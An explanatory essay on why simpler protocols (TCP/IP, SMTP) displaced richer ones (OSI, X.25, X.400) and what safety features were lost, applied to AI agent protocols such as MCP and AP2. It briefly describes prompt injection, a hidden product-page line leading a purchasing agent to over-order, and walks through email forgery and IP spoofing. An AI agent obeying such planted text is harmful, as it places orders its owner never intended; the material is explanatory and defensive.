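# Why simpler protocols displace richer ones, and what happens to their safety features

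## Protocols and the safety features they can carry

A protocol is an agreed set of messages and rules by which two programs communicate. Some protocols do little more than move messages, while others also carry safety features, which let someone check, limit, record or reverse what another party does. Several times since the 1980s, a simpler protocol has displaced a richer one that specified more of these features. TCP/IP, which now carries internet traffic, beat an international design called OSI, and today's email protocol beat a rival called X.400. Similar contests took place in card payments on the web, network management and web programming. Developers are now choosing protocols for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other software. They have not settled how many safety features those protocols will carry.

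### Clients, servers and standards

Most exchanges between programs have a client, which sends a request, and a server, which responds. When someone opens a web page, the browser is the client. It sends a request under HTTP, the protocol of the web, and a server returns the page. *HTTP/1.1*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's standards, defines HTTP as a "stateless" request/response protocol, which means a server can interpret each request without a record of earlier ones. A server's API (application programming interface) is the list of requests it accepts, with the form each must take. A pump supplier's API might have one request for looking up a price and another for placing an order.

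A standard is a published specification that many organisations follow, unlike a private protocol between two firms. It becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A supplier that adopts an ordering standard before any buyer uses it gets nothing for its money, but the same work is well worth the expense once a hundred buyers have adopted it. Early adopters therefore take the risk that nobody will follow them. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a review of past cases for the Internet Architecture Board, describes protocols of this sort, where the cost comes first and the benefit grows as more machines join.

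Wide use also makes a standard hard to change, because a new compulsory field breaks every program that leaves it out. When engineers retrofit a safety feature, adding it to a protocol already in wide use, they often have to make it optional so that old programs keep working.

### Signatures, tokens and agents

A digital signature is data computed with a private key that shows who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer's software reduces the message to a short fingerprint, or hash, and combines the hash with the private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If someone changes "40" to "4" in a signed order, the hash changes and the check fails. The check shows only that someone with the private key signed, so a thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures.

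TLS (formerly SSL), the protocol behind the browser's padlock, encrypts a connection and usually verifies the server's identity. An eavesdropper cannot read an order sent over TLS or change it without detection. However, TLS protects the order only in transit and leaves nothing that an outsider could examine later.

A bearer token is a digital credential that anyone holding it can use, much like a cinema ticket. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the specification for using these tokens on the web, defines them as usable without proof that the holder controls a secret key. Some systems do require this proof, known as proof of possession, which makes a stolen token useless without the key.

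An AI agent acts through tools, which are functions that other software offers to the model, such as searching a catalogue or placing an order. The model writes the tool's name and the values to pass, and an ordinary program runs the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of a supplier's web page as text, and it sometimes confuses the two. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a line hidden in a product page might tell purchasing agents to order ten times the usual quantity. The resulting order comes from the real agent with valid credentials, so checking the sender's identity will not catch it.

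### Six kinds of safety feature

The safety features in protocols fall into six kinds, all of which have familiar counterparts away from computers.

- Identity establishes who sends a message. A hotel clerk who asks for a passport is checking identity.
- Authority establishes for whom the sender acts and within what limits. A company fuel card might pay for diesel up to $100 a day and for nothing else.
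- Commitment is what the sender undertakes to do. A plumber's written quote, good for 30 days, is a commitment with a deadline.
- Approval is a person's consent to a particular act, like a parent's signature on the form for a school trip.
- A record is evidence of what happened. Shop receipts are records, and so is the log in which a warehouse notes each delivery.
- Revocation covers cancelling, undoing and withdrawing permission: calling off a restaurant booking, returning a coat, asking a neighbour to give back the spare key.

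Older lists divide these features differently. In 1991 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, set out five security services in *Security architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT applications*: authentication, access control, confidentiality, integrity and non-repudiation. Authentication checks identity. Access control enforces authority and depends on authorization, which an ITU glossary defines as the granting of rights. Non-repudiation stops a party from later denying what it sent or received, so it needs records. Confidentiality is not among the six kinds because it mainly protects the parties from outsiders. None of the five services lets a person approve a particular act or undo one.

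Recent writing on agents comes closer to the six. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) concentrates on identity and authority. It says third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. The paper treats this as an extension of the way a calendar application gets access to a user's calendar. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in. His World Economic Forum article, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), adds that a person must be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time.

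### An order for 40 pumps

Suppose a purchasing agent at Northfield Water, an invented company, orders 40 pumps from a supplier for $12,000. The pumps arrive with an invoice, and the finance director objects that the job needed only four. What evidence can each side produce?

The agent might have placed the order by sending a bearer token with a short request in JSON, a plain-text format that writes data as named fields.

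```
POST /orders
Authorization: Bearer 7f3c...

{ "item": "P-200 pump", "quantity": 40, "total_usd": 12000 }
```

The supplier's server replies with an order number and the word "ok". Alternatively, the agent might have sent a signed order:

```
{
  "order": {
    "agent": "purchasing-agent-7",
    "buyer": "Northfield Water",
    "item": "P-200 pump",
    "quantity": 40,
    "total_usd": 12000,
    "spending_limit_usd": 15000,
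    "reply_by": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z",
    "approver": "M. Okafor"
  },
  "agent_signature": "MEUC...",
  "approver_signature": "MEQC..."
}
```

Both signatures cover everything inside "order". The supplier answers before the deadline with a signed receipt that contains the hash of the order and the word "accepted".

| Question in the dispute | Bearer-token order | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Someone who held the token | Someone who controlled the agent's key |
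| For whom, and within what limit? | The account behind the token; the order states no limit | Northfield Water, up to $15,000 |
| Did a person approve 40 pumps? | No evidence | Okafor's key signed for 40 pumps at $12,000 |
| Did anyone change the quantity afterwards? | Each side has only its own logs | A changed copy fails the signature check |
| What did the supplier undertake? | An unsigned "ok" | A signed acceptance of this exact order |
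| Did Okafor still have the power to approve it? | No evidence | No evidence |
| Can Northfield cancel? | The protocol has no message for it | The protocol has no message for it |

With the bearer-token order, the finance director and the supplier can each produce a log, but neither has much reason to believe the other's. With the signed order, the dispute becomes internal to Northfield, where someone has to ask Okafor why she signed for 40. The signed order still can't be revoked. Its reply deadline lets an unanswered offer lapse, but doesn't help once the supplier has accepted.

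This comparison slightly understates what bearer tokens can do. A server can store a spending limit with the token and enforce it, and the token itself can hold more than an account name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents today often impersonate their users, so an outside service cannot tell the two apart. It proposes a token that names both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out. With such a token, Northfield's supplier would know that an agent had placed the order, but would still have no proof that anyone had approved 40 pumps.

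The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a real counterpart to the signed order. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* notes that payment systems assume a human who approves a purchase by clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Under AP2, the merchant signs the cart to signal that it will fulfil the order, and the user approves the purchase on a trusted screen. This produces two signed "mandates", one for the goods and one for the payment, and the parties that receive them answer each with a receipt.

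A spending limit adds little when a person has approved the exact total, as Okafor did, but it is useful when the person is away. AP2 therefore lets a user sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum amount, a list of allowed merchants, and the acceptable items and quantities. The agent later signs the finished purchase with its own key, and the merchant checks it against the user's conditions. AP2's designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker, and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in ordinary deterministic code and prohibits language models from operating the trusted screen.

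*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) lists several gaps that even a valid signature leaves. Executives of ChainIT, which has a product to sell in this area, wrote the paper, but the gaps are easy to confirm by thinking them through. An agent can sign after its sponsor has lost the authority to delegate. The screen on which two managers approve a payment may not match the file that the bank receives. Two requests sent at the same moment can each fall within a limit but exceed it together. For example, two orders of $12,000 each satisfy Northfield's $15,000 limit but total $24,000. A server can prevent this only by keeping a running total, which AP2 requires for its budget condition.

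Signatures do not prevent prompt injection either. If a hidden line in the catalogue led the agent to propose 40 pumps and Okafor signed without reading closely, the signed order proves that she approved the wrong quantity. AP2 also lets the company that supplies the agent sign in the user's place, in which case proof of the user's approval depends on trusting that company. Finally, mandates and receipts must still be available when someone needs them as evidence, but the AP2 specification does not specify how long the parties must keep them or how they retrieve them.

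### Three ways to lose a safety feature

If the short JSON request becomes the standard way to order pumps and a rival standard with signed receipts disappears, buyers can end up without those receipts in three ways that need different remedies.

The winning standard may lack the safety feature. If it has no field for a receipt, for example, a supplier who wants to send one has to invent a format that no buyer's software understands. Someone has to write a new specification before suppliers and buyers can exchange receipts.

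A safety feature may also be optional. For example, if a standard has a receipt field that only some suppliers fill in, a buyer cannot count on getting a receipt. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, distinguishes what software makers must implement from what anyone must use. IETF policy at the time required every standard protocol to include strong security but let the people running the software switch it off. Schiller thought this reasonable for closed networks, but warned that protocols meant for closed networks tend to end up on the open internet. An optional feature can become nearly universal if a gatekeeper insists on it. A gatekeeper is a company or authority large enough to make others adopt a feature by refusing those who do not.

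The remaining possibility is that the standard specifies the feature but nobody uses it. Reading the standard would not reveal this. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names, comes close to this case. *Report from the IAB Workshop on Design Expectations vs. Deployment Reality* (Arkko and Hardie, 2021) notes that DNSSEC is not in very wide use, while the certificates that identify websites are. The engineers at the workshop offered several explanations for the difference but did not settle on one.

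A feature can be specified, meaning written in the standard, without being deployed, meaning in actual use. Thaler and Aboba describe three stages at which a protocol can stall. Software makers may never implement it, operators may leave it switched off, or applications may not use it even when it is switched on. Every new protocol starts with all of these problems, and Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting roughly five to ten years before calling one a failure.

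Payments by AI agents are early on that path. AP2 already specifies how to convey what a user authorized, but PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (October 2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange that information. EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standards, is still developing a framework for exchanging it.

The same distinction applies to the standards that lose. If suppliers had been sending signed receipts under the rival standard and stopped when it disappeared, buyers lost protection they once had. If the rival only specified receipts and no supplier ever sent one, buyers were no worse protected after it disappeared. Its disappearance can still be a loss, since the finished design might have come into use later and somebody may now have to produce another. But winning standards have unused features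 too, so nobody can assume that the receipts would have come into use had the rival won. The text of the losing standard is not enough to tell whether buyers lost protection. That takes evidence of use, such as working products, traffic counts or the accounts of people who ran the systems.

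## How TCP/IP displaced OSI and left senders unverified

In the 1970s, American and European engineers were learning to send computer data in packets, small blocks that a network forwards separately. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces their disagreement over how much the network should do. IBM and the telephone monopolies wanted the network to set up a connection before any data moved, much as a telephone exchange does. The French engineer Louis Pouzin and the American Vint Cerf wanted it to forward each packet, or datagram, independently, without a connection.

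The telephone companies' approach became X.25, a standard that the CCITT, the ITU's telephone and telegraph committee, published in 1976. Cerf and Robert Kahn used Pouzin's idea in TCP/IP. OSI (Open Systems Interconnection), an international project that began in 1977, eventually included both approaches.

### A call and a datagram

*Reference Manual for Packet Mode Standards* (Glen, 1987), a US Commerce Department guide, compares an X.25 virtual call to a dialled telephone call. The caller's computer asked the network for a path to another address, exchanged data along it and cleared the call at the end. The caller could often leave out its own address because, according to Farsite's *X.25 Addresses*, the network already held the address of the subscriber on each line and could insert it before passing the request on. Once the call was open, data packets needed only a short channel number,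 as *CCITT X Series* explains.

The network could also refuse a call. Nullroute's *X.25 Closed User Groups* describes lists of subscribers who could call one another. The network's equipment checked the caller's membership before connecting a call, so the caller's own equipment had no part in enforcing it. Membership could be one-way, so that a branch office could receive calls from the group but not place them.

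Calls also cost money. The ITU's contents list for X.25 includes reverse charging, where the receiver pays, and a facility for reporting charges. Oracle's guide to X.25 says that operators charged per call for dial-up access, and that most dial-up services checked that the caller was an approved user.

The sender's software writes both the source and destination addresses in an IP packet's header, and IP does not verify the source address. Routers, the machines that pass packets between networks, need only the destination address to forward them. A computer whose real address is 198.51.100.7 can therefore send a packet that gives 203.0.113.9 as its source, and the packet will normally arrive unless a router along the way checks for false source addresses.

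| | X.25 call | IP datagram |
|---|---|---|
| Before data moves | The network sets up a path | Nothing happens |
| Sender's address | The network can supply it from the subscriber's line | The sender's software writes it |
| Who may contact whom | The network can enforce closed user groups | IP has no such rule |
| Charging | The operator can charge for each call | IP has no messages for charging |
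| What the network must remember | The call, until someone clears it | Nothing about the exchange |

Of the six kinds of safety feature, X.25 offered identity, a crude form of authority, and the basis for a record, but all three applied to a subscriber's line. If Northfield Water had ordered its 40 pumps over X.25, the supplier could have known the order came from Northfield's line, and the operator's bill might have confirmed that a call took place. Neither would have shown whether Okafor approved the quantity, or even who was at the keyboard.

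### Why the checks stayed out of the network

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for TCP/IP. David Clark, one of the internet's early designers, explained the reasoning behind it in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988), which he republished in 2013 with his own comments. He ranks survival first among TCP/IP's aims, meaning that two computers already communicating had to be able to continue after part of the network failed.

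Two computers exchanging data need a record of their conversation, such as which packets have arrived. If the routers keep that record, it is lost when a router fails unless other routers hold copies, and Clark thought reliable copying was hard to build. The designers instead kept the record on the two computers themselves. Clark called this "fate-sharing" because the record is lost only if the computer that needs it is lost too.

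The drawback was that the network kept no record of which computers were communicating with each other. In his 2013 comments, Clark concedes that the design relies on the computers at the ends to work properly, and that without such a record there seem to be few ways to control one that doesn't. He writes that the engineers of 1988 foresaw the problem but had no view on how to think about it.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made a more general case for a plain network in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some functions can be done completely and correctly only with the help of the application at each end of the connection. The application still has to do its part even if such a function is built into the network, although a partial version in the network may improve performance.

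The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network might damage a packet, but the disk might also return the wrong data, or a program might garble the file before sending it. A careful application therefore has the receiving computer read the copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that changes if the data changes) and compare it with the original's. If the two differ, the application sends the file again. This check catches network errors too, so a perfectly reliable network would only reduce the number of retries.

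Saltzer and his co-authors had seen programmers at MIT rely on the network instead. One network there checked packets on every hop between gateways (now called routers), so the programmers assumed their transfers were safe. But a faulty gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while the data sat in its memory, where nothing checked it. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

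The argument also applies to safety features. The ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, confirmed each message that it delivered, but this was of little use to applications, because a sender wants to know whether the other side acted on the message, and only the receiving application can report that. Likewise, the network could confirm that the order reached Northfield's supplier, but only the supplier's own system can accept it. On encryption, Saltzer and colleagues point out that if the network encrypts data for its users, they must trust it with their keys, and the data is readable when it leaves the network at the far end. The application still has to check that the message is authentic.

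This is a good argument for leaving signed orders and receipts to applications, but a much weaker one against checking source addresses. In the file-transfer example, the users at both ends want a correct copy, whereas a forged address comes from a sender who intends to deceive. The receiving application can reject a forged message once it arrives, but by then a flood of such messages may already have filled its connection. Saltzer and his co-authors allow for such cases. They accept that a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking data, and they call their principle a guideline, "not an absolute rule".

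The 1984 paper was also not the origin of IP's design. Clark remarks that his 1988 account never mentions it, perhaps because the early thinking came before the idea had a name. That account gives more practical reasons for the design. TCP/IP had to run over existing networks, including satellite links, packet radio and X.25 itself, so its designers could assume very little about what any of them did.

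### Accountability in last place

Clark ranked seven goals below the basic one of connecting existing networks. In shortened form, they were:

1. Keep communication going when networks or gateways fail.
2. Support several types of service.
3. Work over a variety of networks.
4. Allow distributed management of resources.
5. Be cost effective.
6. Make it easy to attach a computer.
7. Make the use of resources accountable.

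Clark wrote that ordering the goals differently would have produced an entirely different design. A wartime commander cares more about getting messages through than about who used how much capacity, but Clark thought a commercial network would clearly have put accountability near the top.

Clark's seventh goal was about accounting for resources, which meant tracking how many packets flowed and whose they were so that costs could be shared. It was not a decision that nobody needed to know who did what online. Cerf and Kahn had discussed this kind of accounting in their first paper on the protocols. A perfect accounting system might show that Northfield had sent two megabytes to its supplier in March, but nothing about pumps.

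In his 2013 comments, Clark points out that accounting is hard without knowing what counts as an "accountable entity". A network that bills for each call has to settle that question first. X.25 operators therefore had a commercial reason to know which subscriber was calling, and this also benefited the person receiving the call. IP left out accounting, so recipients lost that benefit.

Looking back, Clark noticed that his list omitted security in the wider sense. He wrote that it "does not mention the word 'security'" and that the text on surviving failures contains no hint that someone might cause them on purpose. He found the omission odd and could no longer reconstruct the thinking behind it. When he drew up requirements for a new internet design around 2008, he put security first.

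### Why OSI stalled

British computer-industry representatives, with French and American support, proposed OSI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as an open alternative to the closed systems of IBM and the telephone monopolies. Its reference model divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Separate committees could then write the protocols for each layer.

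Any interested party could take part in OSI, and Russell considers this openness the project's fatal flaw. Each standard had to pass through four stages. Delegates argued over "you will comply" versus "you should comply". According to one delegate, IBM's representatives skilfully exploited the other delegates' quarrels. The committees never chose between virtual circuits and datagrams, so OSI included both.

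The same thing happened inside individual layers. The committee for the transport layer, which does roughly the job of TCP, ended up with five alternative versions, according to Maathuis and Smit's *The Battle Between Standards* (2003). They quote a 1987 trade magazine's estimate that a full test of one OSI transport protocol would take 100 million test scenarios. Much of OSI's richness, then, came from disputes that the committees settled by giving each side its own option, and had nothing to do with safety.

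TCP/IP, meanwhile, was free and already running. ARPA paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, which spread through universities. Anyone could read the specifications at little or no cost, while ISO sold paper copies of its standards. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, whereas TCP/IP was something "you just have to load". In 1989 Daniel Karrenberg, who ran a European network of Unix users, told a reporter that his users never asked whether a program was OSI. They wanted programs that only TCP/IP could run.

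OSI products kept arriving late. In *Why did TCP win?*, Crocker (2025) recalls a conference panel from about 1990 where a speaker admitted that OSI had always been two years away from production use. The speaker insisted that the progress was now real and estimated that OSI would be ready in 1992. Crocker pointed out that this was still two years away. He was on the winning side and told the story some 35 years later, but OSI's supporters were saying similar things at the time. Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, got a standing ovation in 1989 for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

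Governments tried to help OSI. The US Defense Department accepted a recommendation in 1985 to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. Several European governments had OSI-only policies until 1994. According to figures that Maathuis and Smit reproduce, OSI carried an estimated 2 to 4 percent of traffic on multinational companies' networks around 1990 and TCP/IP carried 15 to 18 percent, so most of the traffic used neither.

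Other mandates worked, and they favoured TCP/IP. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. In 1985 the National Science Foundation made TCP/IP a condition of its funding for university internet connections. Both agencies controlled access to a network that people already wanted to join, and the software they required already existed, whereas the buyers of OSI equipment had neither that control nor the software.

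OSI's defenders still have a case. In 1988 the networking author William Stallings judged TCP/IP's file transfer, email and remote login years behind OSI's versions, and Maathuis and Smit agree that OSI's file transfer protocol was superior. The internet later adopted directory services from X.500, an OSI standard. OSI's engineers had also thought harder about growth. When internet addresses began to run short in 1992, several internet leaders recommended considering OSI protocols as part of the solution, and hundreds of engineers revolted and removed those leaders. The engineers designed their own replacement, IPv6, which carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013.

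### Was OSI safer?

On paper, OSI had security services that had no counterpart in TCP or IP. ISO's 1989 security architecture for OSI, ISO 7498-2, had the same five services as the ITU's 1991 text. One of them, non-repudiation, comes in two forms, proof of origin and proof of delivery. Northfield's signed order would prove origin, and the supplier's signed receipt would prove delivery and also serve as acceptance of the order.

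However, ISO 7498-2 is an architecture that lists the services and the layers that might provide them. Other standards had to define the messages before anyone could build a product. It also assigns non-repudiation to the application layer alone, where Saltzer and his co-authors would have put it, so the two camps were closer on this point than their quarrel suggests.

There is little evidence about how widely OSI's security features were deployed, and most of it suggests that they were not deployed widely. In June 1988 a writer in *Data Communications*, quoted by Maathuis and Smit, complained that the standards committees had given security "belated attention" and that it lagged far behind the main protocols. In May 1994 a US federal panel reported that products with OSI security features were only starting to become available. Neither source gives the number of the five services that had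 reached customers. Governments gave up on OSI that same year, so these features can have had little time in general use. The panel also found that the internet's basic routing protocols and directory of names were largely unprotected.

An OSI victory would not have guaranteed verified senders either. One of OSI's two options was a datagram protocol much like IP, which internet engineers rejected in 1992. If that version had won, the sender's software would still have written the source address, and operators would still have had to decide whether to check it. Two OSI applications, X.400 for email and CMIP for managing network equipment, had their own safety features and lost separate contests.

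X.25 predated OSI, which later absorbed it. National telephone companies sold it, European research networks ran on it, and banks used it for electronic banking. When these users moved to plain IP, they gave up caller addresses that the network could supply and membership rules that it could enforce. These were a greater loss than ISO 7498-2, which was mostly a design that might have become useful.

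Maathuis and Smit conclude that TCP/IP won on merit. Buyers could see that its security was weak but cared more about price and availability, and engineers could often fix a protocol's faults later by extending it. Maathuis and Smit rely on what experts wrote in technical magazines at the time, which is a reasonable guide to what a buyer would get from each standard but a poor one to harms that fall on other people, such as forged source addresses.

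### Forged addresses and the filter that protects other people

Sending packets under a false source address is called spoofing. Any reply goes to the false address. TCP requires an exchange of messages before it accepts data, so a forger who can't see the replies usually can't complete it. Some internet servers, though, answer a single packet without this exchange. An attacker can send small requests to many of these servers using a victim's address, and the servers will send their much larger answers to the victim. The victim sees traffic from the servers and has no direct way to tell who prompted it.

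In 2000 the IETF published BCP 38, which recommends that networks check source addresses where their customers' traffic enters. The check is simple in principle because an internet provider knows which addresses it has given each customer, so its router can drop a packet that arrives with any other. The provider is in nearly the same position as an X.25 operator, which knew the subscriber on each line, but it can deliver packets and collect its fees without making the check. Even when a provider does filter packets, the filter confirms only that a packet came from a network entitled to use the address and can't identify the person who sent it.

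*Grey Rhino Warning* (2025), a study of spoofing over IPv6, distinguishes outbound validation, which stops forged packets from leaving a network, from inbound validation, which limits the forged packets that enter it. Inbound validation protects the network that installs it, most obviously against outside packets with internal source addresses. It does little against packets that forge the address of some other outside network, because they look much like genuine ones when they arrive, so the best place to stop them is the network they were sent from.

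Providers therefore have little incentive to filter outgoing traffic. A provider that does so has to configure its routers, keep its address lists current, and risk cutting off a paying customer by mistake, while the people it protects are mostly on other networks. Its own customers remain exposed to forged packets from every provider that doesn't filter. In most contests between standards, an early adopter can hope to benefit once others join, but even the last provider to filter would gain almost nothing from its own filter.

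Progress has been correspondingly slow. CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, asks volunteers to run a program that tries to send forged packets from their own networks. In CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, which covers the past year's tests, 579 of 2,686 networks (22 percent) tested over IPv4, the older version of IP, allowed at least some spoofing. Many of those tests ran behind home or office routers that rewrite addresses and so block forgeries by accident. Excluding those tests, the share is 26 percent (202 of 777 networks). For IPv6 it is 29 percent (244 of 842).

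The Internet Society's *Improving Technical Security* (2013) put the figure at about 25 percent, using data from the same project. The two sets of figures show no sign of a large improvement, but they can't rule out a modest one because the volunteers are not a random sample and have changed over the years.

*Martians Among Us* (2025) cites a much higher figure from a study that used another method at a large European exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another. In that study, 72 percent of the member networks sent packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Some of those packets may result from other kinds of misconfiguration, and a network can let them out while still blocking forgeries of ordinary addresses. CAIDA's direct tests are the better measure of spoofing, although they depend on volunteers and the exchange study does not.

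CAIDA also tries to embarrass networks that let forged packets out by sending their names to network operators' mailing lists every month. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), which covers the United States and Canada, listed a network called ACS-INTERNET that had first failed the test in September 2016. The report found no network that had fixed the problem that month. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) recorded ACS-INTERNET as fixed on 12 March, nearly nine and a half years after the first failure. CAIDA can only publish the names of these networks, whereas ARPA could disconnect a contractor that kept the old protocol in 1983.

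## How SMTP displaced X.400 and left email without proof of sender

Email has the same weakness as IP. The sender's software writes the sender's address, and SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), which has carried internet email since the early 1980s, does not check it. SMTP's rival was X.400, an email system that the CCITT designed as part of OSI and published in 1984. The CCITT added digital signatures for messages and receipts in 1988, but few people used them, and SMTP displaced X.400. Since the 2000s engineers have been adding a weaker proof to internet email, which identifies the organisation behind a message but not the person.

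### Signed messages and signed receipts

X.400 treats a message as a letter in an envelope. The envelope holds addresses and handling instructions, and a chain of servers passes the message from the sender's system to the recipient's. The 1988 revision put security data in the envelope as well. CCITT's *Message Handling Systems* (1988) sets out more than a dozen security services, of which four matter most here:

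- Proof of origin lets the recipient verify who sent a message.
- Proof of delivery gives the sender a receipt for the message that arrived.
- Non-repudiation is a stronger form of both, meant to convince an outsider such as a court.
- Security labels mark a message as, say, "restricted", so that servers can keep it away from systems without clearance.

Suppose Okafor had ordered Northfield's 40 pumps over X.400. Mitchell (1990), in *OSI and X.400 Security*, describes the steps:

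1. Okafor gives her public key to a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for keys. The authority signs a certificate containing her name, her key and the dates between which the key is valid, and the certificate goes into a public directory.
2. Her software puts a check value for the order in a "token" with the supplier's name, the time and a request for proof of delivery, and signs the token.
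3. The supplier's software fetches her certificate, verifies the authority's signature on it, and uses her public key to check the token.
4. The supplier's software signs the order it received, together with the delivery details, and the mail system returns this signature to Okafor in a delivery report.

Of the six kinds of safety feature, X.400 offered identity and a record, and its labels were a limited form of authority. It had no equivalent of commitment, because proof that a message was delivered does not show that the recipient agreed to what it said.

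Mitchell points out that nobody could force a recipient to return a receipt. If the supplier's mail went to a message store, a server that holds mail until its owner collects it, the store had to sign the receipt, so Okafor would learn only that the order had reached the store. If she had encrypted the order, the store could not sign a receipt, because the signature had to cover the readable text. Mitchell also found that the token's signature covered data the software had already encrypted, so in some circumstances a thief could replace Okafor's signature with his own and pass off her message as his.

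### Who used X.400's security

*Adding X.400 Security Features* (Kille, 2026) reports that companies using X.400 did not adopt its security features, either for ordinary email or for EDI (electronic data interchange). EDI is the exchange of orders and invoices between companies' computers, so its users had the most obvious need for signed receipts. Kille worked on the 1988 standard and now runs Isode, which sells X.400 software, so he has little reason to understate its success. Many buyers could not get these features. *CCITT X.400*, a market report written some time after the 1988 revision, complained that many vendors still offered only the 1984 version, which lacked them.

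The 1984 version of X.400 did have unsigned notifications, which reported that a message had arrived or that the recipient had read it. RARE's *X.400(1988) for the Academic and Research Community in Europe* (1994), a report from the association of European research networks, notes that service operators relied on delivery notifications to trace faults. Internet email at the time reported only failures. People who moved from X.400 to SMTP therefore lost unsigned receipts they had been using, while the signed receipts had existed mainly in the standard.

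X.400 survives in aviation, where a system called AMHS carries flight plans and weather reports between countries. The network is still growing. *Outcomes of ACSICG13* (2026), published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, records a new link between Cambodia and Viet Nam, due to enter service in April 2026. ICAO included X.400 security in its AMHS specification from the start, but Kille says Isode's customers showed no interest in it for years. A new edition of the specification is now leading regional authorities to require this security. Signed messages will carry sequence numbers, so a control centre can tell whether it has missed an update to a flight plan. X.400 may not last in aviation either, since *AMHS*, an ICAO presentation by Ávila, describes the exchange of weather data over it as a transitional stage.

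Armed forces used the security features earlier. The first edition of NATO's X.400-based message standard relied on X.400's signatures and encryption, but the second replaced them with a format that secure internet email also uses. *Registration of Military Message Handling System (MMHS) Header Fields* (Melnikov and Lunt, 2012) specifies how to carry the special fields of military messages over internet email. Isode reports that military systems now widely use this method, although NATO has not officially standardised it.

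### How to forge an email

Postel (1982), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, defined the exchange that email servers still use. Suppose a thief wants Northfield's supplier to send 40 pumps to a warehouse he has rented. His computer connects to the supplier's mail server and sends these lines:

```
HELO mail.attacker.example
MAIL FROM:<billing@attacker.example>
RCPT TO:<orders@pumps.example>
DATA
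From: M. Okafor <okafor@northfield.example>
To: orders@pumps.example
Subject: Urgent order

Please send 40 P-200 pumps to our new depot at 12 Dock Road.
.
QUIT
```

The server answers each command with a numeric code. HELO gives the name of the sending computer, which the thief can choose. MAIL FROM gives the envelope sender, the address where the server should report any failure, and the server replies "250 OK" without checking that the thief owns it. RCPT TO names the recipient, and the server does check that this mailbox exists. If it doesn't, the server replies "550 No such user".

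After DATA, the server treats everything up to a line containing only a full stop as the text of the message. That text includes the From line, the only sender that most people see. SMTP does not require the From line to match the envelope sender, and there are good reasons for the two to differ. For example, a mailing list puts its own address on the envelope so that failure reports go to the list instead of the author. The supplier's clerk opens an order that appears to come from Okafor. The thief could also have put her address on the envelope, and the server would have accepted it.

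SMTP still has no built-in way to authenticate senders, and most of the remedies are outside the protocol, as Klensin and Murchison (2026) note in *Core Email A/S*, a draft guide to the current email standards.

### Why SMTP won

X.400 seemed likely to beat SMTP easily. Jakobs points out in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?* that nearly all Western governments and many large suppliers supported X.400, that it met a real need by connecting incompatible email systems, and that SMTP had hardly any users in Europe in 1984. Ten years later, RARE still expected the 1988 version of X.400 to become the preferred protocol between organisations in European industry and government. More than 50 commercial providers in Europe had already connected their services using the 1984 version.

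Internet email came free with Unix. RARE observed that workstations arrived with the software installed, and that anyone who disliked it could download another program for free. Internet engineers could also add features without changing the existing servers. When users wanted attachments and accented letters, a new standard called MIME encoded them inside ordinary messages, which those servers could already carry.

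Jakobs puts much of the blame on X.400's own faults, including poor timing and inadequate first products. People who dealt with those products remember them badly. Crépin-Leblond (2025), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 69, Issue 11*, called X.400 "unreliable" and "flimsy", and so complex that one small discrepancy in the settings could stop it working. Purvy (2025), on the same mailing list, recalled that the network company 3Com hired a French firm to build an X.400 product. It never worked properly, and 3Com eventually gave up on it.

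These are old memories from a list run by internet enthusiasts, but Harald Alvestrand, a Norwegian email engineer, made a similar complaint in 1995 in *X.400 has functionality beyond Internet Mail*. He warned that required functions that nobody uses make products more expensive and less reliable, and tend to stop working after a while. One example was X.400's ability to resume an interrupted transfer. Some early products claimed to support it but answered every request to resume with "unable to recover".

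X.400 addresses were another burden. Lisse (2020), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 10, Issue 1*, worked out what his own would have been:

```
G=Eberhard;S=Lisse;O=Lisse;P=Lisse;A=Paratus;C=na
```

The "A" field in an X.400 address names the service provider, so a user would have needed a new address whenever they changed provider. The owner of an internet domain can move it to another provider and keep the same address.

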